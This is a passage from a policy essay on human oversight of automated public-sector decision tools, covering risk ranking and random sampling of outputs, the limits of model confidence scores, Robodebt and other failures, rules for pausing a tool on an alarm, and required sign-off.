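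The US definition gives agencies another way to avoid classifying a tool as high-impact. If an official makes the final decision, an agency can argue that the official's judgement was the principal basis for it and the AI was only an aid. Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of doing this. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), she writes that the department lists several immigration and border tools as not high-impact even though the memorandum presumes that they are.

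Froude reports that, in the public inventory of its AI uses, DHS says staff do not fully rely on these outputs when they decide or act. One of the tools, an Anduril surveillance tower, scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS argues that the AI only signals the presence of something it has learned to recognise. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. On her reading, the tower's output is the principal basis for sending them.

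The department has a point about false alarms, since an agent who reaches the spot can see whether the tower has misidentified a cow as a person, much as the caseworker could see the doubled wages. But the memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions, and sending officers to confront someone is an action that happens before any human check on the ground. The remaining dispute is whether the encounter itself significantly affects the person's rights. Froude thinks it can, even without an arrest.

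Her broader argument, that nobody can judge an AI output independently after seeing it, is less well supported. Allegheny County's call screeners were clearly influenced by the tool's scores, yet they still noticed many that were too low. If any influence at all made a tool high-impact, the category would also be too large to help an agency decide what to review first.

A more serious problem is that the department's defence is circular. Human review is one of the safeguards required for a high-impact tool, and the classification would also require DHS to train the reviewers and assess the risks. If having reviewers is enough to keep a tool out of the category, the agency avoids the rules meant to make their review good. Governments could prevent this by classifying a tool by what happens to someone when its output is wrong and nobody corrects it. In the rent example, a wrong score delays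 the first payment before the caseworker has opened the file, so the tool would be high-impact however well he reviews it.

### Ranking outputs: finding errors and estimating the rest

Once an agency is using a tool, it can rank individual outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, and 500 are wrong. Staff have time to review 1,000 and notice every error in the outputs they review.

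If staff review 1,000 outputs at random, they will find about 50 errors. If a good ranking puts 300 of the 500 errors in the top tenth, staff who review that tenth will find all 300, six times as many for the same effort. But they learn nothing about the 200 errors in the other 9,000 outputs, including how many there are, so they can't tell whether the ranking caught nearly all the errors or barely half.

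The agency can find out by reviewing only the 800 outputs ranked riskiest, which contain 260 errors in this example, and using the remaining 200 reviews on a random sample of the other 9,200.

| How staff spend 1,000 reviews | Errors found | Estimated error rate among unread outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | about 50 | about 5% |
| The 1,000 ranked likeliest to be wrong | 300 | unknown |
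| The top 800, and 200 at random from the rest | about 265 | about 2.6% |

The 9,200 lower-ranked outputs contain 240 errors, so a sample of 200 will turn up about five. Scaling five up gives an estimate of 230. This estimate is rough because the sample could easily have contained two or nine errors by chance. An agency that found five could be fairly confident only that the true number lay between about 75 and 530. If it sampled 200 outputs every month for a year and the tool's performance stayed the same, its combined estimate from all 2,400 would usually fall within 60 of the true monthly figure. However, staff would miss about 35 errors a month that they would have found by following the ranking alone.

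Benefit agencies already use random samples to measure how much money they misspend. DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains that the official estimates of fraud and error come from a statistically representative sample of claims, and distinguishes them from the results of fraud investigations. An agency could estimate its tool's mistakes in the same way.

Reviewing some random cases also helps to keep a ranking accurate. DWP feeds the results of caseworkers' reviews back into its advances model. If caseworkers saw only high-scoring requests, the model would have little chance to learn about frauds unlike those it already flags. Including some randomly chosen requests would give it that chance. In the rent example, the claim with the forged tenancy agreement scored just 12, so only a random sample would be likely to include it.

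This estimate assumes that staff notice every error, but they probably miss some. If they noticed only 60 per cent, as in the earlier examples, they would find about three errors in the sample and estimate that 140 remained instead of 240. Reviewers who miss errors therefore make a tool look safer than it is. An agency could guard against this by having a second person read the sample without seeing the first person's answers.

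The agency must also decide how much weight to give the size of an error. A 20 per cent chance of losing £5 is a smaller expected loss than a 2 per cent chance of losing £800 in rent, so ranking by likelihood alone would put the two cases in the wrong order for most tenants. It also has to decide whose losses to count. DWP judges Targeted Case Review mainly by the overpayments it recovers or prevents, and a ranking built for that aim would put underpaid claimants near the bottom.

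### Why a model's confidence is a weak guide

The easiest way to rank outputs is by the model's confidence score. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers. But a model usually calculates its confidence from the same data and learned patterns as its answer. Allegheny County's tool could therefore have been wrong with high confidence, because it had no access to the family histories that the faulty database queries had lost.

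Language models assign a probability to each small piece of text they produce, given the text before it. A program can read this probability, but it measures how expected the piece was. It is a good guide to correctness only if someone has checked, for the same task and prompt, that answers scored at 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time.

Yorke's experiment, published in November 2026, shows how much can depend on how the task is set up. She had OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tried eight reasonable setups, varying, for instance, whether the model was given worked examples or told to reason before answering. All eight agreed with the human coders between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the time. She then applied the same hypothetical rule to each setup,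 under which any output with an extracted probability below 0.99 would go to a reviewer.

Under the default setup, the rule flagged 36 per cent of outputs and was fairly useful. Unflagged labels matched the human coding 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for all labels. At these rates, a reviewer would have seen roughly 240 of the 365 labels that differed from the human coding. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of outputs, or about 11, because nearly every score was close to 1. About 370 labels that differed from the human coding would have gone unreviewed. Across the eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, so a change that an engineer might regard as a detail of the prompt could leave reviewers with almost no cases or far too many.

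Part of this may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model wrote out its reasoning, her program sometimes read the probability before the final answer, so the score may not have reflected confidence in that answer. The experiment shows that an agency can have a rule for human review that works on paper but sends almost nothing to a human, though it does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke covered one task and one older model, and did not test what reviewers would have done with the outputs they received.

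Another option is to run the tool several ways and review only the cases where the answers differ. In Yorke's experiment, that would have sent 291 questions to reviewers. It would have skipped another 191 where all eight setups gave the same label but the human coders gave a different one. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, since many questions touch on several topics. Even so, the eight setups were versions of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems.

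An agency could rank cases better by using evidence from outside the model, such as conflicts between two sets of records, missing fields, unusual household types, or features that recur in the decisions its tribunals overturn. None of these would catch everything, so the random sample is still needed. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but do not consistently call for agencies to report how outputs reach reviewers.

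### What staff can do with the errors they find

A good ranking of outputs matters most when staff judge the tool poorly, because it can make even mediocre reviewers useful. In the earlier example, staff who reviewed every output did net harm once they objected to more than 3.2 per cent of the right ones. In the top tenth of the ranking, where 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same staff would notice 180 of the errors. They could then object to about 26 per cent of the 700 right outputs before doing more harm than good.

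The same people would worry about telling staff why a file was selected for review, because a caseworker who knows that the agency suspects an error may find one where there is none. DWP's advances model offers a partial remedy. Caseworkers receive a mixture of high-risk and control cases with the risk score removed, and do not know whether the model sent them a particular request. An agency could similarly mix likely errors with random cases, but it would still have to show staff the output they were checking and any specific conflict in the records that they needed to resolve.

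People who think oversight fails because staff lack power expect less from ranking cases by risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the value of error detection depends on whether people can detect the errors at all, whether the particular reviewer can, and whether the available interventions work. Ranking only makes reviewers more likely to encounter an error. If staff notice 180 errors in the riskiest tenth of cases but correct only a fifth of them, 36 people get a better decision. Ranking can still help staff make the case for repairing the tool, since forty doubled payslips are much easier to recognise as a pattern in one week's pile than scattered over a year. But someone has to be able to act on the pattern, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a separate layer of oversight from correcting single outputs.

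Green's view leads to different priorities. He wants agencies to meet a higher standard of proof where errors would do more harm, so he has reason to welcome a ranking of uses by potential harm, as long as agencies don't rank their own uses. He would also want public approval before an agency ranked citizens by suspicion, because deciding whom to suspect is itself a policy. He might value the 200 random reviews in the example most, even though they correct only about five decisions, because they provide evidence on whether the agency should use the tool at all.

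That evidence has to reach someone with power over the tool. Suppose one month's sample contains 15 errors instead of the usual five. The caseworkers can correct those 15 claims, but the sample implies that nearly 700 others are wrong, and nobody has read them. Only someone who can suspend the tool or order a search through its past decisions can help those claimants.

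## Whether a warning should stop the system

A sample with 15 errors instead of the usual five is a warning, and someone has to decide whether the tool keeps running while the agency finds the cause. Under a *pause on alarm*, the agency decides in advance that a defined warning will suspend the tool until someone has examined the problem. The best argument for such a rule is Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering welfare debts, which applied fixed rules to tax and benefit records and involved no machine learning. The government used it for more than four years, even though frontline staff, government lawyers and tribunal members all objected to its method.

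### Turning a yearly wage into a debt

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a financial year. Robodebt divided that sum evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight, a method called income averaging.

A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $13,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $500 in each fortnight she spent on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing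 the bill to $2,860. In fact, she owes nothing. Her tax and benefit records are both accurate, so an official who checked them for mistakes would find none.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains why the savings depended on removing staff from the process. The Department of Human Services, which ran benefit payments, had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatched files a year. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this plan. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

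In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and to write off $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who had not paid anything. Several people took their own lives in cases linked to the scheme, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

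### What staff checked

Robodebt went through several versions between July 2015 and November 2019, and the amount of human review changed sharply between them. The Australian Public Service Commission lists a manual programme, the Online Compliance Intervention, and two successors.

| Period | What staff did before the department raised a debt |
|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required pay details from the employer |
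| Manual programme, from 2015 | Handled cases by hand, but relied on the tax figure if the recipient did not respond |
| Online system, from 2016 | In most cases nothing, because the recipient had to correct the figure online |
| Later versions, to November 2019 | Handled many more enquiries, while the department went on using averaging |

So officials did not review most debts under the online system. The department's figures show that by 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the system. Managers could have predicted this, because only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots and the department planned to average the income of anyone who did not.

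In effect, recipients became the reviewers and had to find pay records up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters and told its compliance officers to send people back to the website.

When journalists began to report false debts in December 2016, the department said it used averaging only when people chose not to engage. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces an internal email in which Karen Harfield, the general manager for compliance, made that claim. She had almost no experience of averaging, and specialists had drafted the text for her. The claim was wrong. The Royal Commission found that some people had logged on and confirmed their yearly earnings, as the letter asked, without any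 warning that the department would then average the figure and bill them. Harfield had known since about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022).

### Staff who saw the fault

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw the problem during the manual programme. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes emails that Taylor sent to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. She wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Staff handled each case at this stage and could sometimes see that the debt was false, but their instructions left them no way to act on it.

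In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, told staff by email that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied to her directly the next month that others were misleading Campbell and that the method had changed dramatically in 18 months. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

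Another employee, Mr Simpson, told the Royal Commission that he and colleagues had noticed "clear and obvious examples" of incomes calculated from invalid assumptions. Managers replied that it was not their role to question policy. *Robodebt royal commission Centrelink worker bombshell* reports his evidence and describes an office spreadsheet that ranked compliance officers by calls made and debts raised, so an officer who stopped to look for a missing payslip would have dropped in the ranking.

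These employees judged the method correctly but could not change it, which supports the view that staff lack power. However, the evidence is selective, because a public inquiry tends to hear from people who turned out to be right, and nobody counted the officers who raised false debts without noticing. The fault was also one that staff tend to catch, because a payslip showed what a person had earned and when. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the same officers would have been good at correcting a forecast.

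### Legal advice that nobody had to finish

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, its legal and policy staff raised the central objection, advising that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers by telling them the scheme would not use averaging, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct.

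The question came up again in January 2017, during the public outcry. Campbell was on leave, and her stand-in asked what legal authority the department had for averaging, because he kept hearing that it had always done things this way. Over the following week, lawyers found some arguments in favour. One lawyer considered them weak and drafted a recommendation to seek outside advice, but the version dated 13 January left it out.

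On 11 January another lawyer in the same department had answered the question while advising a different team on a different matter. He wrote that staff could not divide an annual amount by 26, because they had to assign income to the fortnights in which people earned it. On 23 January, after the chief counsel asked colleagues for relevant advice, he sent this to her office. She later said that she had not read the replies as they came in and had arranged for another lawyer to analyse them, but that lawyer did not remember any such arrangement.

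The chief counsel also recommended a full outside legal review. The deputy secretary in charge of the scheme had already written that she did not want to "scare the horses", and the review did not go ahead.

Two inquiries disagree about how the January work ended. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had ordered staff to stop preparing the advice so that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no direct evidence of such an order and too little other evidence to infer one. The lawyers had kept working for several days after Campbell returned, then waited for the compliance managers, their internal "client", to say whether they wanted outside advice. The later finding is more useful for designing a pause because it means that a serious legal doubt can lapse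 without anyone suppressing it, if the people running the tool can decide whether to have it answered.

### A pause that examined the wrong problem

The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that Human Services paused Robodebt's online system in January 2017 while it fixed problems with recipients' experience of it. Ministers and officials concentrated on letters, screens and ways for recipients to respond, and did not set out to fix the income averaging.

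Around this time Harfield suggested declaring a "major incident", which would have let the department reconsider the assumptions behind the whole measure. By Harfield's account, the deputy secretary angrily dismissed the idea and said that she alone could make that decision. The deputy secretary, who had the power to declare a major incident, was also responsible for delivering the scheme.

When the Ombudsman investigated and pressed Social Services for its legal advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the proposal to address it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Social Services deputy secretary had intentionally misled him, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. In April 2017 he reported that the system produced accurate debts from the information available. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes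 report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) publicly criticised usability, communication and testing. The online system resumed, still using averaging, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Further warnings followed. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department reworked those cases with other evidence and otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. It corrected individual cases even though the tribunal's reasoning applied to the whole system. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never had it finalised. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on his office's recommendations. Weeks earlier, government lawyers had told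 Human Services that averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who was suing over it.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, had rejected the method in September. The New Daily's *Robo debt scheme halted* (2019) quotes the minister calling this "a further refinement" that concerned a "small cohort" of people.

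Robodebt is also a difficult case for supporters of institutional oversight, because Australia already had several independent bodies that could examine the scheme. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commissioner called it disheartening that these checks were ineffective. Some relied on the departments for information, and others could decide only individual cases.

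The Dutch childcare benefits affair followed a similar course. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error. For part of the affair it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications staff should check, though harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one large fraud investigation and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The memo became public in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In both countries an internal lawyer had identified the problem by early 2017, but no rule required anyone to stop and respond.

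### Writing the rule before the alarm

The agency in the rent example could write its rule before it switches the tool on, while nobody yet has savings or a reputation to defend. It should base some alarms on numbers, such as the share of sampled decisions that a second official overturns. It should also treat certain events as alarms: a written opinion from a government lawyer that the method is unlawful, a tribunal decision that rejects the method itself, or reports of the same fault from caseworkers in three teams.

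A single report from a caseworker should start an examination with a deadline. It should not stop the tool by itself, because a misunderstanding might then hold up thousands of payments. But a complaint that is only passed to managers may end in a polite meeting, as Taylor's did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers have constructive processes for reviewing and responding to staff feedback. It also recommended that draft legal advice be finalised within three months unless the agency records a decision not to finalise it, with reasons. Three months is a long time for a tenant, so an agency would need a faster answer when a doubtful method is already affecting payments.

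The power to stop the tool should belong to someone who is not responsible for its savings or launch date. In the rent agency, this might be the head of internal audit. A duty officer could make the first, temporary stop, so that a fault discovered on a Friday does not continue until Monday. Managers could argue for lifting the pause but could not refuse to start it.

People also need to know what happens to them during a pause. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. The agency could extend this protection to everyone whose debt came from the doubtful rule, because many people won't know they have grounds to object. For new claims, the safest default is usually to pay provisionally and check later. The agency must also tell people that it may ask for the money back, or a provisional payment could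 become another surprise debt.

Investigators need direct access to files, old legal advice and the staff who gave the warning. The Ombudsman's experience in 2017 shows the danger of relying on a department's summary. Investigators should also examine the objection people actually made. A new telephone number on the letter would have helped many Robodebt recipients, but it would not have fixed the calculation, which treated average income as a person's actual pay for each fortnight.

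Restarting the system should require a written answer to that objection from someone outside the team that runs it. Otherwise an agency can use a pause to let public anger subside. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems. They found that institutions sometimes respond with delay or partial concessions, and that the challengers' successes were often partial or reversible. They advise challengers to treat promised changes as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

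Another Australian pause had a better restart condition because it depended on a court's decision. The Guardian reported that the Department of Social Services would suspend debt recovery based on a related method, income apportionment, while it awaited the outcome of a federal court appeal against a tribunal ruling. The department still had an interest in how the court ruled.

### Setting a numerical alarm

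Suppose a second official re-decides a random 500 of the agency's decisions every month and normally overturns 4 per cent of them, or 20. The figure will vary by chance even if the tool stays the same. Its standard error, which measures the usual size of that variation, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points.

An alarm set three standard errors above normal sounds at 4 + (3 × 0.88) ≈ 6.6 per cent, which means at least 34 overturned decisions in a month. A more sensitive alarm, set at two standard errors, would sound at 29.

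| Alarm level | Decisions overturned | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching a rise to 6% in a month | Chance of catching a rise to 8% in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors | 29 or more | about 1 in 32 | 60% | 97% |
| Three standard errors | 34 or more | about 1 in 450 | 25% | 86% |

A government could tolerate either level for one tool, but if it monitored 100, it would get around 38 false alarms a year at the lower level and two or three at the higher. If most alarms are false, officials will soon learn to explain them away. But the higher level would usually miss a rise in the error rate from 4 to 6 per cent in the first month. For a tool that makes 10,000 decisions a month, that rise means 200 more wrong decisions.

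An agency could use both levels. At 29, it would read more files within a week while the tool kept running. At 34, or after two months in a row at 29 or above, it would suspend the tool. It could also set a lower trigger for errors that do more harm, such as wrongly stopping someone's rent.

This alarm depends on a random sample. If the agency counted successful appeals instead, a tool that discouraged people from appealing would look safe. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so few people could have known what to appeal against.

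### A tool that is wrong from its first day

A numerical alarm detects change, so it can miss a tool that has had a high error rate from the start. Suppose 30 per cent of a new tool's decisions are wrong from the first month, and the second official finds every error. If the agency treats that month as normal, the three-standard-error alarm will sound only when the error rate reaches about 36 per cent. The tool could run for years without setting off the alarm, and officials could truthfully report that its performance is stable.

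Comparing the tool's decisions with earlier practice would reveal the fault. If 4 per cent of officials' decisions had been overturned before the tool was introduced, the alarm could be set at 34 overturned decisions from the first month, and the sample would contain about 150. In 2015 Human Services could have taken 500 mismatched files, had officers obtain the payslips as before, and compared the resulting debts with the averaged ones. It never properly evaluated the pilot or the manual programme before launching the online system.

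The department said in its 2017 defence that it had used averaging for decades, but officers had previously done so in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Now the department was applying the formula to people automatically, without their agreement. An alarm that tracked how often officials obtained actual pay records over time would have detected the change at once.

Even a good comparison fails if the second official makes the same mistake as the tool. Someone instructed that averaging is lawful would recalculate the student's $2,600, get the same answer and overturn nothing. The sample would then show an error rate near zero for a method that was unlawful in every case like hers. A written legal objection therefore has to count as an alarm by itself, however low the measured error rate is. If the lawyer who objected is mistaken, the pause gives a more senior or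 independent lawyer time to say so.

### What a pause costs

Stopping debt recovery is fairly cheap. Robodebt took about $746 million over 52 months, or about $14 million a month. A three-month pause in early 2017 to get an independent legal opinion might have delayed the collection of around $43 million. If the opinion had supported income averaging, the government could still have collected most of it.

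Pausing a tool that processes new claims can hurt the people the pause is meant to protect. Suppose the rent agency receives 10,000 claims a month, and its tool normally sends 1,000 of them to caseworkers, who spend 20 minutes on each. That takes 333 hours a month. Without the tool, caseworkers would have to check every claim, which would take 3,333 hours. If they can find 500 hours, they will decide 1,500 claims and leave 8,500 tenants waiting. After a second month, the backlog would be 17,000 claims.

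Provisional payment avoids that backlog but costs money. If 400 of the 1,000 claims the tool would have flagged were too high by an average of £150, paying them all would put £60,000 a month at risk. A government might reasonably accept that risk to keep thousands of tenants from falling behind with their rent. It would be much harder to accept if organised fraudsters learned of the pause and submitted hundreds of forged claims, so the agency might keep checking identities during the pause.

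An agency can often respond to a warning by suspending only part of the tool. In the rent example, the fault lay in the rule that matched payroll records. Suspending that rule would release the 41 tenants with doubled wages and leave the other checks in place. Statistical models are harder to divide this way because many inputs contribute to one score. An agency that wants to be able to pause part of a tool should therefore ask for that option before signing the contract.

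A firm rule has another drawback that is harder to measure. If every alarm delays payments and embarrasses a minister, managers may press staff not to record the errors that would trigger one. Fixed samples and a separate audit team make it harder to keep errors off the record. Robodebt's leaders discouraged criticism even without such a rule. SBS reports that a later inquiry found 12 officials had breached the public service code 97 times, and described intimidating senior leaders under whom employees felt unable to raise risks.

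### Legal duties to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to provide a stop button, and Article 26(5) leaves the decision to stop the system to the agency using it. If the agency has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. It does not have to wait for proof of harm. But Article 26(5) does not specify who inside the agency makes the decision or what error rate would count as a reason, and it does not guarantee that claimants will be paid while the system is suspended.

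In the United States, a government memorandum requires federal agencies to stop using a high-impact AI tool that does not meet minimum practices, such as an impact assessment and staff training, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency could follow all of these practices and still make wrong decisions, although they also include monitoring for harmful effects.

Robodebt might have fallen outside both sets of rules. The preamble to the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a yearly wage by 26 is a simple rule of that kind. A government that wants a duty to stop harmful systems would therefore have to base that duty on what the software does to people, whether or not it is called AI.

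## Whether required sign-off makes anyone responsible

A duty to suspend a harmful system achieves little if everyone in the agency thinks the duty is someone else's. *Sign-off* is meant to prevent this by requiring a named person's recorded approval before a tool goes into use or a decision takes effect. In the rent example, the head of the benefits agency might have to sign before anyone switches on the scoring tool, and could keep a bad tool from being used on any claimant by refusing. The caseworker might have to sign each letter rejecting a claim, but declining to sign would stop only that letter.

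The arguments for requiring sign-off are much the same whether someone signs for a tool or for an individual decision. A recorded name gives a tribunal, a journalist or a tenant someone to question. Sign-off also creates a pause, because nothing happens until the person signs, whereas an override interrupts a process already under way. People who expect to be questioned also have a reason to find out beforehand how the tool performs, such as how often a score above 70 is wrong. These benefits depend on the person realistically being able to refuse.

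### Approving a tool before anyone uses it

Canada's federal government sets the approval an automated tool needs by its impact level, from I to IV. Under the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force until June 2025, tools at Levels I and II needed no special approval. A Level III tool needed approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official. A Level IV tool needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sits outside the department and could refuse it. From Level II upwards, the department also had to get a review from an outside expert and publish at least a summary before launch, so whoever approved the tool could read more than the project team's own account.

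In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme approve tools at the lower two levels. The same official would approve a summary of how the tool was fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes this as a signed report confirming compliance. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger "senior-level accountability" among the improvements.

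Canada's rules also apply to tools that only support an official's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that its caseworkers make the decisions, as the US Department of Homeland Security did when it classified its border tools.

But the level depends on a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, with Level III starting at 51 per cent. Under this guidance, departments that don't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a tool would score 88 points, or 52 per cent, if the team could answer every question. If the team doesn't know the answers to questions worth five of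 those points, the score falls to 83, or 49 per cent, and the tool drops to Level II. Under the pre-2025 rules, it would then no longer have needed the deputy head's approval. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead would encourage the team to find out.

Asking the head of a programme to approve its tools creates the same conflict of interest as letting Robodebt's deputy secretary decide whether to declare a major incident. The programme head probably knows the work best and should sign something, but someone with no stake in the launch also needs the power to refuse approval.

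US federal agencies, by contrast, need a signature to skip one of the minimum practices that Memorandum M-25-21 sets for high-impact AI. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary of them.

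A waiver at least records who decided to do without a safeguard and why. But the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants it, and the White House described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" when it issued the memorandum. The procedure also doesn't apply when an agency classifies its tool as low-impact, because such a tool has no minimum practices to waive.

### Approving each decision

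The EU's AI Act requires a double check for one kind of output, remote biometric identification, which includes using facial recognition to find a stranger in a database. Under Article 14(5), the agency may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Like the Act's other duties for sensitive uses, this one does not apply until December 2027.

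The word "separately" matters because a checker who sees that a colleague has approved a match may examine it less carefully. Suppose a system returns 100 false matches and each checker would notice 60 per cent of those she examines properly. The first checker lets 40 through, and a second, working independently, catches 24 of those, leaving 16. If the second sees the first's approval and properly examines only a quarter of the 40, she catches six, leaving 34. Even independent checkers will make some of the same mistakes, because a close resemblance between two faces can fool them both.

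*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two offices in Brazil's Federal District, the area around the capital, that used layers of approval for text drafted with generative AI. One office handled disciplinary cases for the health department, and many of its staff had trained in health rather than law. They put a legal question, without names or case numbers, to a chatbot loaded with ten relevant laws, rules and manuals. They then added the facts of the case to the chatbot's outline outside the tool. The official responsible for the document reviewed the whole text, and the head of the unit approved it before it became official. Legal responsibility stayed with the person who signed.

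In 2024, its first year of working this way, the office's average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days. It handled 1,581 cases, each with about 2.8 decisions, memoranda and adjudications, or roughly 4,400 documents in total. One person validating them all over 250 working days would have to validate nearly 18 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about three hours a day, which is possible but leaves little time to look up the laws a draft cites.

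The second office, an internal control unit in the economic development department, had a lighter load. It produced 419 documents in 2025, fewer than two per working day. Each went through its drafter, a direct supervisor and the official who signed it. At that pace, all three could realistically read every document carefully. The average processing time still halved, from 34 days to 17.

The health office's official report said that nobody had reported any AI-related problems. That could mean the reviewers caught every error, the drafts contained few errors, or nobody found the errors that got through. A count of the drafts the unit head sent back, with reasons, would help distinguish these explanations. Gomes argues that faster work did not lower quality because the number of documents per case held steady or grew, but that measures quantity. He discloses that he devised the method, taught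 the course, managed both units and signed the report on the first. The two offices show that staff can approve every document and still work faster, but they don't show that this approval catches mistakes.

### The person nearest the accident

The main objection to required sign-off is that it can turn the person who signs into what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over how it behaved. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

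One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve was shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish built the concept from a few such histories, so it explains how blame can shift to the nearest person but not how often it does.

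Required sign-off could make it even easier to shift blame in the way Green describes, because it gives investigators a name and a date, and the name is usually that of someone junior. Without sign-off, investigators must at least work out who was involved. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a signature alone doesn't make the person who signed morally responsible.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit went through several layers of approval. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality image from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The accompanying document carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for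 the shop. She had seen the theft only on video, but she picked out Williams. A prosecutor approved the warrant request and a magistrate signed the warrant. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

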